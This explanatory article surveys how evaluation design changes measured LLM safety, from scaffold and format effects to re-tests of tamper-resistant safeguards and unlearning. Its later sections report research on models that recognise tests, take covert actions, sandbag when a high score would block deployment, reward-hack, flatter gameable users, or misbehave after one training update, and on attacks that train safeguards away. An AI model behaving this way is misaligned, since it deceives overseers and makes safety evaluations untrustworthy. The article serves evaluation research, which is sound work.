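The models were Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2, in the versions available in February 2026. Each answered the same 2,617 items from four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Items | What counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 | Choosing the true answer over common misconceptions |
| BBQ | 800 | Choosing the correct answer, which is "unknown" if the passage doesn't settle the question |
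| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | Answering 375 harmless requests and refusing 125 harmful ones |
| Sycophancy | 500 | Choosing an opinion other than the one the user would like to hear |

A program compared the multiple-choice answers with a key, and a judge, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the responses to XSTest and OR-Bench.

Every model answered each item directly and through three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt. Models used a tool in only about a quarter of the logged runs, so this scaffold was often just a different prompt. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, which the first copy may then revise once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into sub-questions. Separate calls to the model each answer one sub-question without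 seeing the original question, and a final call sees the full question and combines their answers.

This gives 6 × 4 × 2,617 = 62,808 responses. Gringras excluded 2,696 of them, including 2,000 sycophancy responses that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the intended Gemini 3 Pro, which left 60,112.

| Condition | Safe responses | Change from direct use (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
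| Direct use | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

A fall of 7.3 points means about one additional unsafe response for every 14 questions. But this pooled figure depends on the mix of benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered the TruthfulQA score by 19.3 points and the BBQ score by about 8. It made no significant difference to sycophancy, and it improved the results on XSTest and OR-Bench because the models refused fewer harmless requests. A study with fewer TruthfulQA questions and more harmless requests would have reported a smaller fall from the same behaviour.

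The change also varied by model. Opus fell 15.5 points and DeepSeek fell 15.1, while Llama and Gemini each gained almost a point.

### Testing for the absence of an effect

An ordinary significance test can reject the hypothesis that an effect is zero but can't confirm it, as PsyTeachR's *Appendix D — Equivalence Testing* explains. A non-significant result may only mean that the researcher collected too little data. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the effect is at least as large as some margin, then checks whether the data rule this out.

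Gringras preregistered a margin of 2 points in either direction. The procedure uses two one-sided tests, one of whether the effect is above −2 and one of whether it is below +2, and both must succeed at the 5 percent level. In practice, this means checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −2 and +2.

The interval was −1.19 to −0.30 for ReAct and −1.37 to −0.28 for the multi-agent scaffold, so both passed. Neither interval includes zero, and both scaffolds were also significantly worse than direct use. A scaffold can pass and still be significantly worse because a real effect can be smaller than 2 points.

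With a margin of 1 point, both scaffolds would have failed. Someone who sets the margin after seeing the data can always pick one that gives the desired answer. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2021) treats such margins as a problem for this reason. The same test would suit a developer who claims that training for mathematics left a model's safety unchanged, because a non-significant difference between the two safety scores would not be enough to show that.

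Equivalence on average can hide large effects that cancel. When Gringras tested each scaffold on each benchmark, only 4 of the 12 comparisons passed the equivalence test. The multi-agent scaffold raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points and sycophancy resistance by 2.1. On BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer, it lowered accuracy from 84.9 to 67.9 percent. It also lowered GPT-5.2's overall score by 3.9 points and raised Llama's by 3.8.

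The wording of the critic's instructions may explain the BBQ result. In a further experiment with 300 BBQ questions, Gringras had each model review its answers in several steps. Neutral review instructions changed accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. Instructions that strongly urged the model to look for bias lowered accuracy for all six, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral). Models looking for bias may decide that a question is unanswerable even when the passage answers it.

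### The missing answer options

Gringras suspected that map-reduce did badly because the workers received parts of multiple-choice questions without the answer options. In a sample of 150 runs, half of the original questions contained recognisable options, but at most 4 percent of the workers' prompts did.

To test this explanation, Gringras gave every worker the options and instructed it to consider them. Five models answered the same 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ.

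| Model | Direct use | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The first three columns of figures are safe answers out of 200. For Opus, almost the whole loss disappeared with the new prompt, so it is hard to interpret the original fall as a loss of safe behaviour. The missing options explain the loss less well for GPT-5.2 and not at all for Llama. The new prompt added an instruction as well as the options, so the recovered share is not a clean estimate of how much of the loss came from the missing options.

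Someone who deploys a map-reduce system might still care about the full 7.3 points if its users also ask multiple-choice questions, but few users do.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items

Because of the missing options, Gringras tested whether the answer format affects safety scores when no scaffold breaks up the question. The five models other than Gemini answered 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended versions, directly and through a simplified scaffold in which every call included the full question. The table combines the direct and scaffolded results, which had almost identical totals.

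| Test | Items | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The three safety scores rose by about 5 to 20 points in the open-ended version, while the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell by 9 points. The effect on sycophancy may be large because the multiple-choice version shows the model the agreeable answer, which it has to come up with itself in the open-ended version.

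The format also changed the order of the models. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in the multiple-choice version, with 57.1 percent against 42.1 for Opus, but Opus led by 75.0 to 60.0 in the open-ended version. An evaluator who used only one format would not see this reversal.

These differences reflect a change of scorer as well as a change of format, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a judge marked the open-ended ones. A lenient judge alone could have raised the safety scores. In the February post, Gringras argued that such a judge would also have raised the scores for MMLU and facts about AI, which did not rise. But the judge had a separate rubric for each test, so it could have been lenient on sycophancy and strict on MMLU. And the comparison for facts about AI rests on only ten items, with a confidence interval from −16 to +15 points.

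The October version acknowledges both problems and recommends that people re-score the responses without knowing where they came from. Until someone does, the table shows only how much a safety score can move when an evaluator changes both the format and the scoring that normally goes with it.

### One scaffold, two directions

Map-reduce changed sycophancy resistance by only 0.4 points on average across the models. But on the same 500 items, Opus fell 16.8 points, from 49.0 to 32.2 percent, and Llama rose 18.8 points, from 11.0 to 29.8 percent.

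If these were one model before and after training, with Llama's scores as the starting point, the training gain would be 38.0 points in direct use and 2.4 points under map-reduce. The effect of map-reduce probably differs more between two companies' models than it would between a model and its trained successor, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and don't estimate the gains from real training.

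An exploratory analysis in the March version suggests why the two models moved in opposite directions. The sycophancy items begin with a description of the user, including political views. If the model leaves these views out when it splits the question into sub-questions, the workers cannot tailor their answers to them. Opus included political views, values or opinions in its sub-questions for 50.4 percent of the items, and Llama did so for 25.8 percent.

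| | Direct use | Map-reduce, views left out | Map-reduce, views included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 46.0% | 18.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 35.8% | 12.4% |

Llama's improvement came almost entirely from items where the views were missing, while Opus's decline came mostly from items where they were present. A text-matching program identified the views, and the models may have included them more often for items that were harder anyway. The pattern is therefore only suggestive evidence that the views caused the difference.

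### Eighteen specifications and 384

The preregistration listed 29 choices that could affect the results, including the judge model, the treatment of partial compliance, the statistical model, the minimum response length and the temperature. Gringras planned to analyse 1,000 to 2,000 combinations but produced two smaller specification curves instead.

The primary curve varies three choices:

- **Benchmarks:** all four, all except sycophancy, or all except XSTest and OR-Bench.
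- **Models:** all six, all except DeepSeek, or all except Opus.
- **Unreadable answers:** counted as unsafe or left out.

The specification curve covers 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 specifications. Map-reduce lowered safety significantly in all of them. Its odds ratio for a safe response, compared with direct use, ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 with a median of 0.62. The multi-agent effect was significant in 15 specifications and the ReAct effect in 12.

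How unreadable answers are scored can reverse a small effect. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, 1.0 percent of Gemini's direct answers were unreadable, compared with 3.4 percent under the ReAct scaffold. ReAct appears to lower Gemini's safety by 1.6 points if these answers count as unsafe, and to raise it by 0.6 points if they are left out.

The exploratory curve varies nine choices over five models. The paper does not name these choices, but Gringras has released the analysis code. Of the 384 specifications, 256 include map-reduce. The odds ratio for map-reduce was below 1 in 249 of these, and significantly so in 233. The median odds ratio was 0.76.

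The multi-agent result was not robust. In the main analysis, this scaffold lowered safety slightly but significantly, but in the exploratory curve, 74.2 percent of the specifications show a significant improvement. A researcher who published only one analysis could have reported either conclusion with a small p-value.

The map-reduce result is convincing as a description of these scores, but the primary curve provides little evidence about what caused the result. All 18 specifications use the same responses, which came from a scaffold that withheld the options from the workers. Removing a benchmark or a model cannot reveal that problem, just as Auspurg and Brüderl's 486 regressions could not reveal a variable missing from all of them. The curve also leaves out the answer format, which had some of the largest effects in the study.

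Gringras found two bugs in a side experiment with commercial scaffolds by reading the responses next to their scores. The specification curves had not revealed either bug. One answer extractor read the pronoun "I" at the start of a sentence as the letter of an answer, which created most of a 48-point gap between two scaffolds. Another program left out the answer options for BBQ questions, so no model ever chose "unknown".

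### What a keyword rule would have found

Gringras also compared a keyword-based refusal classifier with a judge on five exploratory findings. The classifier tended to misclassify long, explanatory refusals as partial compliance.

| Finding | Keyword classifier | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in refusals of harmless requests under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
| Change in exact three-way agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
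| DeepSeek's change on borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Workers' responses that leak harmful information | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| Where the models enforce safety | Three distinct patterns | Distinct for clear cases, similar for borderline ones |

Only the first finding is about the same under both rules. The keyword classifier would have created, reversed or overstated the other four.

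The comparison of leaks is somewhat one-sided. According to the March version, the judge re-scored only the 160 of 407 responses the classifier had flagged, and confirmed 18. It could remove false alarms but not find leaks the classifier had missed, so the true rate may be above 4.4 percent. The judge is still much more believable than the classifier, because most of the flagged responses contained nothing harmful.

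### How reliable is an overall safety score?

A developer may want to combine several benchmarks into one safety score. Whether that score would rank models consistently is a question for generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests with several tasks or raters. It divides the variation in scores into parts and asks how much of it would carry over to other tasks of the same kind. In its simplest form, the reliability coefficient is

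*G = V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × benchmark)/n)*

where *V(model)* is the variance due to consistent differences between models, *V(model × benchmark)* is the variance due to models doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others, and *n* is the number of benchmarks. If every benchmark gave the same differences between models, *G* would be 1. If the models had no consistent differences, it would be 0.

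Gringras estimates *G* at 0.251. By this formula, about a quarter of the variance in the models' average scores reflects differences that other benchmarks would also show, and the rest depends on which four benchmarks the evaluator used. The interaction variance would have to be about 12 times the model variance, because 1/(1 + 12/4) = 0.25. An evaluator would then need 48 benchmarks to reach a reliability of 0.8.

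The 95 percent confidence interval, however, runs from 0.000 to 0.879. At the lower end, an overall score would be useless for ranking models, while at the upper end, four benchmarks would already be enough. The data therefore do not establish whether a combined score is reliable. Showing that it is unreliable would require the whole interval to lie below an agreed minimum, by the same logic as an equivalence test.

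The February and March versions gave *G* as 0.000 and concluded that the models' rankings "reverse completely" across benchmarks. The interval for *G* in those versions reached 0.752, so the conclusion was too strong. Reporting each benchmark separately is still sensible, because a developer can do so without knowing *G*.

The choice of scaffold explains only 0.5 percent of the variance in the marks, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1 percent. The 0.5 percent figure can make the effect of a scaffold look smaller than it is, because each mark is either safe or unsafe and most of the variance comes from differences between individual responses. A 7.3-point fall in one of four conditions contributes less than 1 percent of the variance, even though it means about one additional failure for every 14 questions in that condition.

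### Deviations, corrections and a conflict of interest

The preregistration set a limit of 1,024 tokens per call for direct use and 2,048 for the scaffolds, but a configuration error applied the lower limit to both. The limit affected Gemini most. On XSTest and OR-Bench, 42 percent of its responses with detailed logs used at least 1,000 tokens in the final call, compared with 2 percent of GPT-5.2's. Across the study, 519 of the 625 empty responses that Gringras excluded had reached the limit.

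Gringras also added Mistral after registering the plan, replaced the planned statistical model with a simpler one, and could not set GPT-5.2's temperature to zero. Rubin (2025) argues that when a preregistered procedure allows deviations, preregistration does not help readers judge how severely the procedure tested a hypothesis. The argument has some force for the ReAct and multi-agent effects, which are no longer significant when GPT-5.2 is excluded. It matters less for the map-reduce effect, which barely changes.

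Preregistration made the failed predictions visible. Gringras made four predictions about particular benchmarks, and only the one about sycophancy held. Another was that scaffolding would have no effect on TruthfulQA, which instead showed the largest fall.

Some results changed considerably between versions of the paper.

| Result | February or March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses analysed | 62,808 | 60,112 |
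| Pooled effect of map-reduce | −7.3 points | −7.3 points |
| Effect of map-reduce on sycophancy resistance | +2.5 points | +0.4 points |
| Effect of open-ended format on BBQ | +16.2 points | +4.8 points |
| Refusals of harmless requests under map-reduce, keyword classifier | +32.1 points | −15.3 points |
| Same, judge | +1.2 points | −13.7 points |
| *G* | 0.000 | 0.251 |

The format effect on BBQ is smaller in the current version because the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0 to 94.3 percent, while the open-ended score stayed at 99.2 percent. The headline result held after all the corrections. But a reader who relied on the March version would believe that the format effect was more than three times the current estimate, and that the keyword classifier had produced a false rise in refusals.

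Gringras built the evaluation software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, and an earlier Claude model had written the sycophancy items. When Opus is excluded from the analysis, the fall under map-reduce is 5.6 points and still highly significant, but the two smaller effects are no longer significant. Opus had one of the largest losses under map-reduce, which would be surprising if the software were simply biased towards it.

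Leaving out Opus's scores does not remove its influence on the software, however. Its suggestions about prompt layout or answer extraction could have made the other models look worse than they are. Gringras considers this a moderate risk and recommends repeating the study with software built using a different model.

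## Safety-training claims re-tested under other conditions

A published safety gain describes what a model did in one evaluation. Researchers have since repeated several of these evaluations with a different question format, a more realistic test or a different kind of model, and sometimes changed only the random seed. Many of the re-tests use open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further.

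### Safeguards meant to survive further training

A little further training can remove ordinary safety training from an open-weight model. The 2024 papers introducing RepNoise and TAR reported that these methods could largely prevent this. Both methods change how the model internally processes harmful material and aim to make that change hard to reverse. The gain is how much safer a protected model is than an unprotected one after someone has tried to train the safeguard away.

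Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested the released models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented those examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues changed only the order and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training settings, the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. The developers' figures fell within the range of the new results, so they had accurately reported one run. When Qi and colleagues used another implementation of the same training procedure, the protection failed more consistently.

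Although the worst of five runs is a poor summary of a typical attack, it is relevant to the developers' claim, which concerned a determined attacker who can also try five times.

TAR is meant to make a model "unlearn" knowledge useful for building weapons and then resist relearning it. Its developers tested this with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The protected model scored about 25 percent on the biology questions, no better than guessing. The developers reported that two of three attacks failed to raise this score and that the third raised it to about 45 percent. When Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times, the best run of every attack exceeded 60 percent, close to the model's score before TAR.

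TAR's developers tested 28 attacks and reported a good average. Qi and colleagues object that an average is the wrong summary for a security claim, because an attacker will use whichever attack works. A later version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reports that the developers found contaminated training data and retrained their models. Resistance then held for 500 training steps in every data order they tried, but varied at 1,000. The original claim was for up to 5,000 steps, but changing the data order had undermined it.

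### Unlearned answers in another format

The standard WMDP evaluation scores the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters instead of a written answer. Qi and colleagues put the same biology questions into the model's usual chat template, let it respond freely, and had GPT-4o and human readers identify the chosen option in the text. The first released version of TAR scored more than 45 percent this way, compared with about 25 percent on the standard evaluation. Its weights were the same in both tests, so the model had kept more of the knowledge than the standard score suggested.

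The measured gain from unlearning shrinks by the full 20 points or more only if the original model scores no higher in the new format.

The second version of TAR passed this test, with no jump in accuracy when the format changed. But it had become too sensitive to harmless biology questions, and TAR also lowered performance on a wider range of ordinary tasks than its developers had tested. The second version would have looked like a clear improvement in an evaluation with only hazardous questions.

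Qi and colleagues also trained the protected model further on material that should not have contained the hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy on the hazardous questions largely recovered. They argue that this could not have happened if the model had lost the knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes the same problem across the field, where evaluations check whether a model's outputs have changed but attacks reveal what remains in its weights.

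### Tamper resistance after 2025

Developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of further training, but the best result in tests by other teams is several hundred steps, according to an observation cited in *TamperBench* (2026). Dozens of defences exist, and it is hard to tell which works best without a shared evaluation, so *TamperBench* offers a standard set of attacks and tests. *TamperTest* measures safety throughout the further training, not only before and after it, to distinguish safeguards that fail early from those that fail late.

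The choice of random seed can change which defence looks better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared RepNoise with BECON and reran two of the attacks with three seeds. The table gives harmfulness scores, where lower is better.

| | RepNoise, attack 1 | BECON, attack 1 | RepNoise, attack 2 | BECON, attack 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 15.7 | 27.5 | 9.6 | 34.3 |
| Seed 2 | 44.4 | 24.6 | 46.2 | 33.1 |
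| Seed 3 | 36.9 | 24.6 | 42.2 | 32.9 |
| Average | 32.3 | 25.6 | 32.7 | 33.4 |

RepNoise does better than BECON under both attacks with the first seed and worse under both with the other two. On average, BECON is ahead under the first attack and the two are nearly level under the second. Three seeds are too few to estimate RepNoise's average well, but they show that its first result was unusually good.

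Another approach is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reported that this makes a model resistant to tampering. It seems more secure than unlearning, because the model never acquires the knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-tested the claim and easily reproduced the apparent resistance in the unfiltered model by changing its parameterization, the way its weights encode what it does. It concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance once parameterization is taken into account. Filtering can still keep knowledge out of a model that nobody trains further.

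Parameterization matters because models with identical outputs can respond differently to further training. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, which are 1 and 1 in one version and 10 and 0.1 in another. Both versions return the input unchanged, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. But a small training update with the same step size moves the second version's output about 50 times as far.

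Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that even an unlimited number of questions cannot establish that a model's good behaviour will survive one training update. They also trained language models to pass standard tests of privacy, jailbreak safety and honesty and then misbehave after a single update on harmless data. The experiment shows that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. The proof also limits multiverse analysis, because every prompt template, extractor and judge works with the same model's outputs. A safety gain could hold under all of them and still disappear after an update.

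### Anti-scheming training and the recognition of tests

Models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. This is a particular problem for research on scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes joint work with Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. The researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They then trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against such behaviour before acting.

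The main tests were 26 evaluations that other researchers had built independently of the training tasks. OpenAI also tested on conversations that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, where a typical deception is falsely claiming to have finished a task.

| Test | Before training | After training | Reduction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% | 12.6 points | 33 to 1 |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 8.4 points | 29 to 1 |
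| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% | 17.2 points | 2.2 to 1 |

The improvement carried over to realistic chats, but about one in seven still contained deception. OpenAI treats the chat result as the weaker one, which is true of the ratio, but in percentage points it is the largest reduction in the table. OpenAI also warns that the two kinds of test use different methods, so neither comparison between them is exact.

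One possible reason for the difference is that the models recognised the scheming tests as tests. Anti-scheming training made them mention being tested more often in their reasoning. Covert actions became more common when the researchers edited the reasoning to remove thoughts about being tested, and less common when they added such thoughts. Recognising the tests therefore affects the behaviour they are meant to measure.

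Let *A* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. The measured rate of covert actions is then

*rate = A × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − A) × (rate when it does not)*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model acts covertly in 1 percent of the test runs it recognises as tests and 16 percent of those it doesn't. If it recognises 20 percent of test runs, the measured rate of covert action is 13 percent. If training raises recognition to 60 percent and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls by 6 points to 7 percent, though the model is no more honest when it believes the situation is real. The real figures are difficult to estimate because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

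*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a follow-up that OpenAI published in March 2026, tracked this kind of reasoning through the original training of o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the share of alignment-test responses with remarks about being in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. They also studied what they call metagaming, a broader habit of reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model.

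They then compared a late checkpoint from that stage with the version of o3 that OpenAI released after further training, including alignment training. In a test where the model is under pressure to falsify a log, misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In another, where the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, deliberate underperformance and other misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. Whether the further training appears to have reduced misaligned actions therefore depends on the test.

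Metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent in the log test and rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent in the other, moving in the same direction as misbehaviour in both cases. Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not treat the fall as proof of better motives, because the model may only have stopped writing such thoughts down. Recognition of tests does not fully explain good results either, since models often misbehaved in tests where they reasoned a great deal about oversight.

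An evaluator can at least measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, before and after training. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), which studied whether reinforcement learning makes a model's behaviour depend more on oversight, did this at every checkpoint by looking for unprompted remarks and by asking the model directly. Both measures were near zero before and after training, so recognition is unlikely to explain the change it found. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 seldom expressed a firm belief that it was in a safety evaluation. The model did so more often on tasks about safety research and when it answered without explicit reasoning, so one overall recognition rate may not apply to every test.

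### When the environment decides the direction

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested whether earlier safety training protects a model when later reinforcement learning rewards it for pleasing users. They trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three environments. Half the simulated users were "gameable", meaning they liked responses that would harm them in the long run, such as encouragement to start smoking. The other half preferred sound advice.

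A judge scored how harmfully the model exploited each user, and the main measure was the difference between the two groups:

*exploitation gap = harm score with gameable users − harm score with other users*

A model that learns to give bad advice only to people who want it has a large gap. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between model size and the largest gap during training.

| Environment | Correlation of the gap with model size |
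|---|---|
| A therapy chatbot discusses a user's existing problems | −0.84 |
| A general chatbot advises on a new harmful habit | +0.81 |
| A chatbot discusses politics | +0.72 |

Larger models exploited users less when acting as therapists, but more in the other two roles. To find the reason, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the general-advice environment more like the therapy one. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation between model size and exploitation. The result approached the therapy pattern only after they also stated the user's vulnerability openly and removed the difference in writing style between the two kinds of user. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at telling from a user's tone when flattery will work.

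According to the paper's subtitle, the direction of safety training's effect depends on environment design, but most of the evidence concerns model size. The researchers compared models with and without safety training only in the therapy environment. Two base models with 7 billion parameters became about as exploitative there as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. This is good evidence that safety training protected the models in that environment. The researchers did not test whether it has no effect or does harm in the other two.

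Ordinary safety scores would not have predicted these results. Of seven existing benchmarks, only the sycophancy benchmark correlated strongly with exploitation in the general-advice environment (−0.87). In the therapy environment, its correlation was +0.31 and not statistically significant.

### A judge's taste for length and style

The reward in these experiments came from a language model that estimated how satisfied each user would be. Eshuijs and colleagues examined which features of a response changed this estimate. Warnings and refusals lowered the reward in all three environments. In the two advice environments, advice to see a professional also lowered it, while asking the user a question raised it. If a developer used the same language model to measure progress, the model being trained could score higher by asking more questions and giving fewer warnings, even if its advice had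 not improved.

Length can create a similar false gain in preference training. Suppose that two models are equally good, but the judge prefers the longer of two responses 70 percent of the time. Before training, neither model tends to write longer responses, so each wins half the comparisons. After training, one model's response is longer in 80 percent of the pairs. Its win rate rises to 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 percent, a 12-point gain that comes entirely from length. Such a gain is likely if the judge, or people with similar tastes, also chose the preferred responses in the training data.

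AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares a model's responses with those of a reference model, had this problem. When Dubois and colleagues asked one version of GPT-4 for shorter or longer answers, its win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), they introduced a correction based on a regression:

*log-odds of winning = model term + length term + instruction term*

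The length term depends on how much longer one response is than the other, and the instruction term depends on how difficult the request is. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often the model would win if both responses were equally long. The range for the same GPT-4 model narrowed to 41.9–51.6 percent. The corrected model ranking also agreed better with human votes on Chatbot Arena, as the correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

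Correcting for length can remove part of a real gain, because a model that learns to include a necessary safety warning or a missing step gives responses that are both better and longer. Developers should report both the raw and the corrected win rates. The correction also covers only length, while judges may favour lists, headings or a confident tone as well. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2024) found that judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following, and that judges prioritised style over factual accuracy and safety. A higher win rate is therefore weak evidence of a safety gain unless a separate safety test also shows one.

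These experiments used older judges, but a false gain is still possible. In *Apertus 1.5*, DPO lengthened the 70-billion-parameter model's average chat response from 253 to 495 tokens, so a judge biased toward longer responses would favour the version after DPO.

### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to respond similarly when a prompt's wording or the sampling method changes. It needs no correct answers, because the model learns from its own responses. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven versions of it to models they had deliberately trained to misbehave in one of four ways: reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour that develops after narrow training on, for example, risky financial advice), sycophancy, and reliance on misleading patterns in the training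 data.

The table gives the share of runs in which the misbehaviour became less common, for the five versions tried on models of all sizes.

| Misbehaviour | Models with 7 to 20 billion parameters | Models with 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 61% | 100% |
| Reward hacking | 58% | 0% |
| Misleading patterns | 46% | 90% |
| Sycophancy | 24% | 40% |

Consistency training made sycophancy worse in most runs at both model sizes. It usually reduced reward hacking in the smaller models but increased it in all ten runs with the larger ones, by an average of 23 points. Those ten runs used only two closely related models and one random seed, so more large models need to be tested before the reversal can be treated as a general rule.

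The sycophancy result also depends on the starting model. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the instruction-trained version. Sycophancy also increased in 18 of 20 runs when an independent reward model, rather than the model being trained, chose the training examples, though only by 1.5 points on average.

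The paper contradicts itself about how to interpret scores on StrongREJECT, a general safety test. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and it went up in 489 of 494 runs. The text of one appendix treats higher scores as safer and concludes that the training "substantially restores" safety, but the caption beside it and the main text treat them as more harmful. StrongREJECT's rubric, in which a refusal scores 0, supports the caption. The appendix also reports that 46.5 percent of runs reduced misalignment and improved safety, but those runs reduced the trained-in misbehaviour while the model complied more with harmful requests.

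Even with the right direction, the rise is hard to interpret because the rubric also gives 0 to a reply too vague and unconvincing to help anyone. The models may have scored near zero at first because their narrow training had left them unable to give detailed answers. If so, part of the increase reflects recovered ability.

Lost ability could also explain some of the best results. Two versions of consistency training reduced reward hacking in 95 and 100 percent of runs with the smaller models, but the appendix lists their average MMLU scores as 25.7 and 28.2 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. A model that can barely answer questions may be unable to exploit a scoring flaw. These capability figures need checking, because the appendix's averages for the 482 runs with the other five versions come to about 52 percent when grouped by method but 33 percent when grouped by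 model.

Africa and Mani tested the fall in emergent misalignment more thoroughly than any other gain. A judge had scored each response's alignment from 0 to 100, and Africa and Mani counted responses scoring below 30 as misaligned. They recalculated the results for 75 trained models using five cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Runs that improved | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7% | −1.6 points |
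| 25 | 97.3% | −4.3 points |
| 30 | 97.3% | −4.3 points |
| 35 | 96.0% | −6.7 points |
| 40 | 96.0% | −6.7 points |

The direction of the effect was the same at every cut-off, but its size varied by a factor of four. Most of the improvement was in borderline responses, and the worst ones changed less. The five cut-offs are only three distinct tests, because moving from 25 to 30 or from 35 to 40 changed nothing. How often training helped depended more on which runs were included than on the cut-off. In the paper's main analysis, emergent misalignment fell in 71.9 percent of the 160 runs.

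None of these re-tests is a full multiverse analysis of a safety-training gain. Africa and Mani varied the judge's cut-off but not the judge or its instructions. Qi and colleagues varied the random seed, the training software and settings, and the question format, but did not test every combination of these choices. Their results show specific conditions that can reverse a claim, but not how often a safety gain would hold across all reasonable combinations.

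## Reversals on public leaderboards and in published scores

Evaluation settings have also changed results in ordinary use. A leaderboard runs many models through one harness, so a fault in the harness can affect thousands of scores before someone asks why a good model scored poorly.

### Three versions of MMLU

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 2023 users noticed that its MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA models were far below the ones Meta had published. Analytics India Magazine describes the dispute that followed over whether LLaMA was better than Falcon, a rival model. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares eight models under three public implementations of the test. All three put five worked examples before each question, but they score the answers differently:

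- **The original code**, by the benchmark's creators, compares the probabilities of the letters A to D and picks the highest.
- **HELM**, from Stanford, gives credit only if the right letter is what the model would actually write next.
- **The EleutherAI harness**, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the full answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it.

| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
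|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

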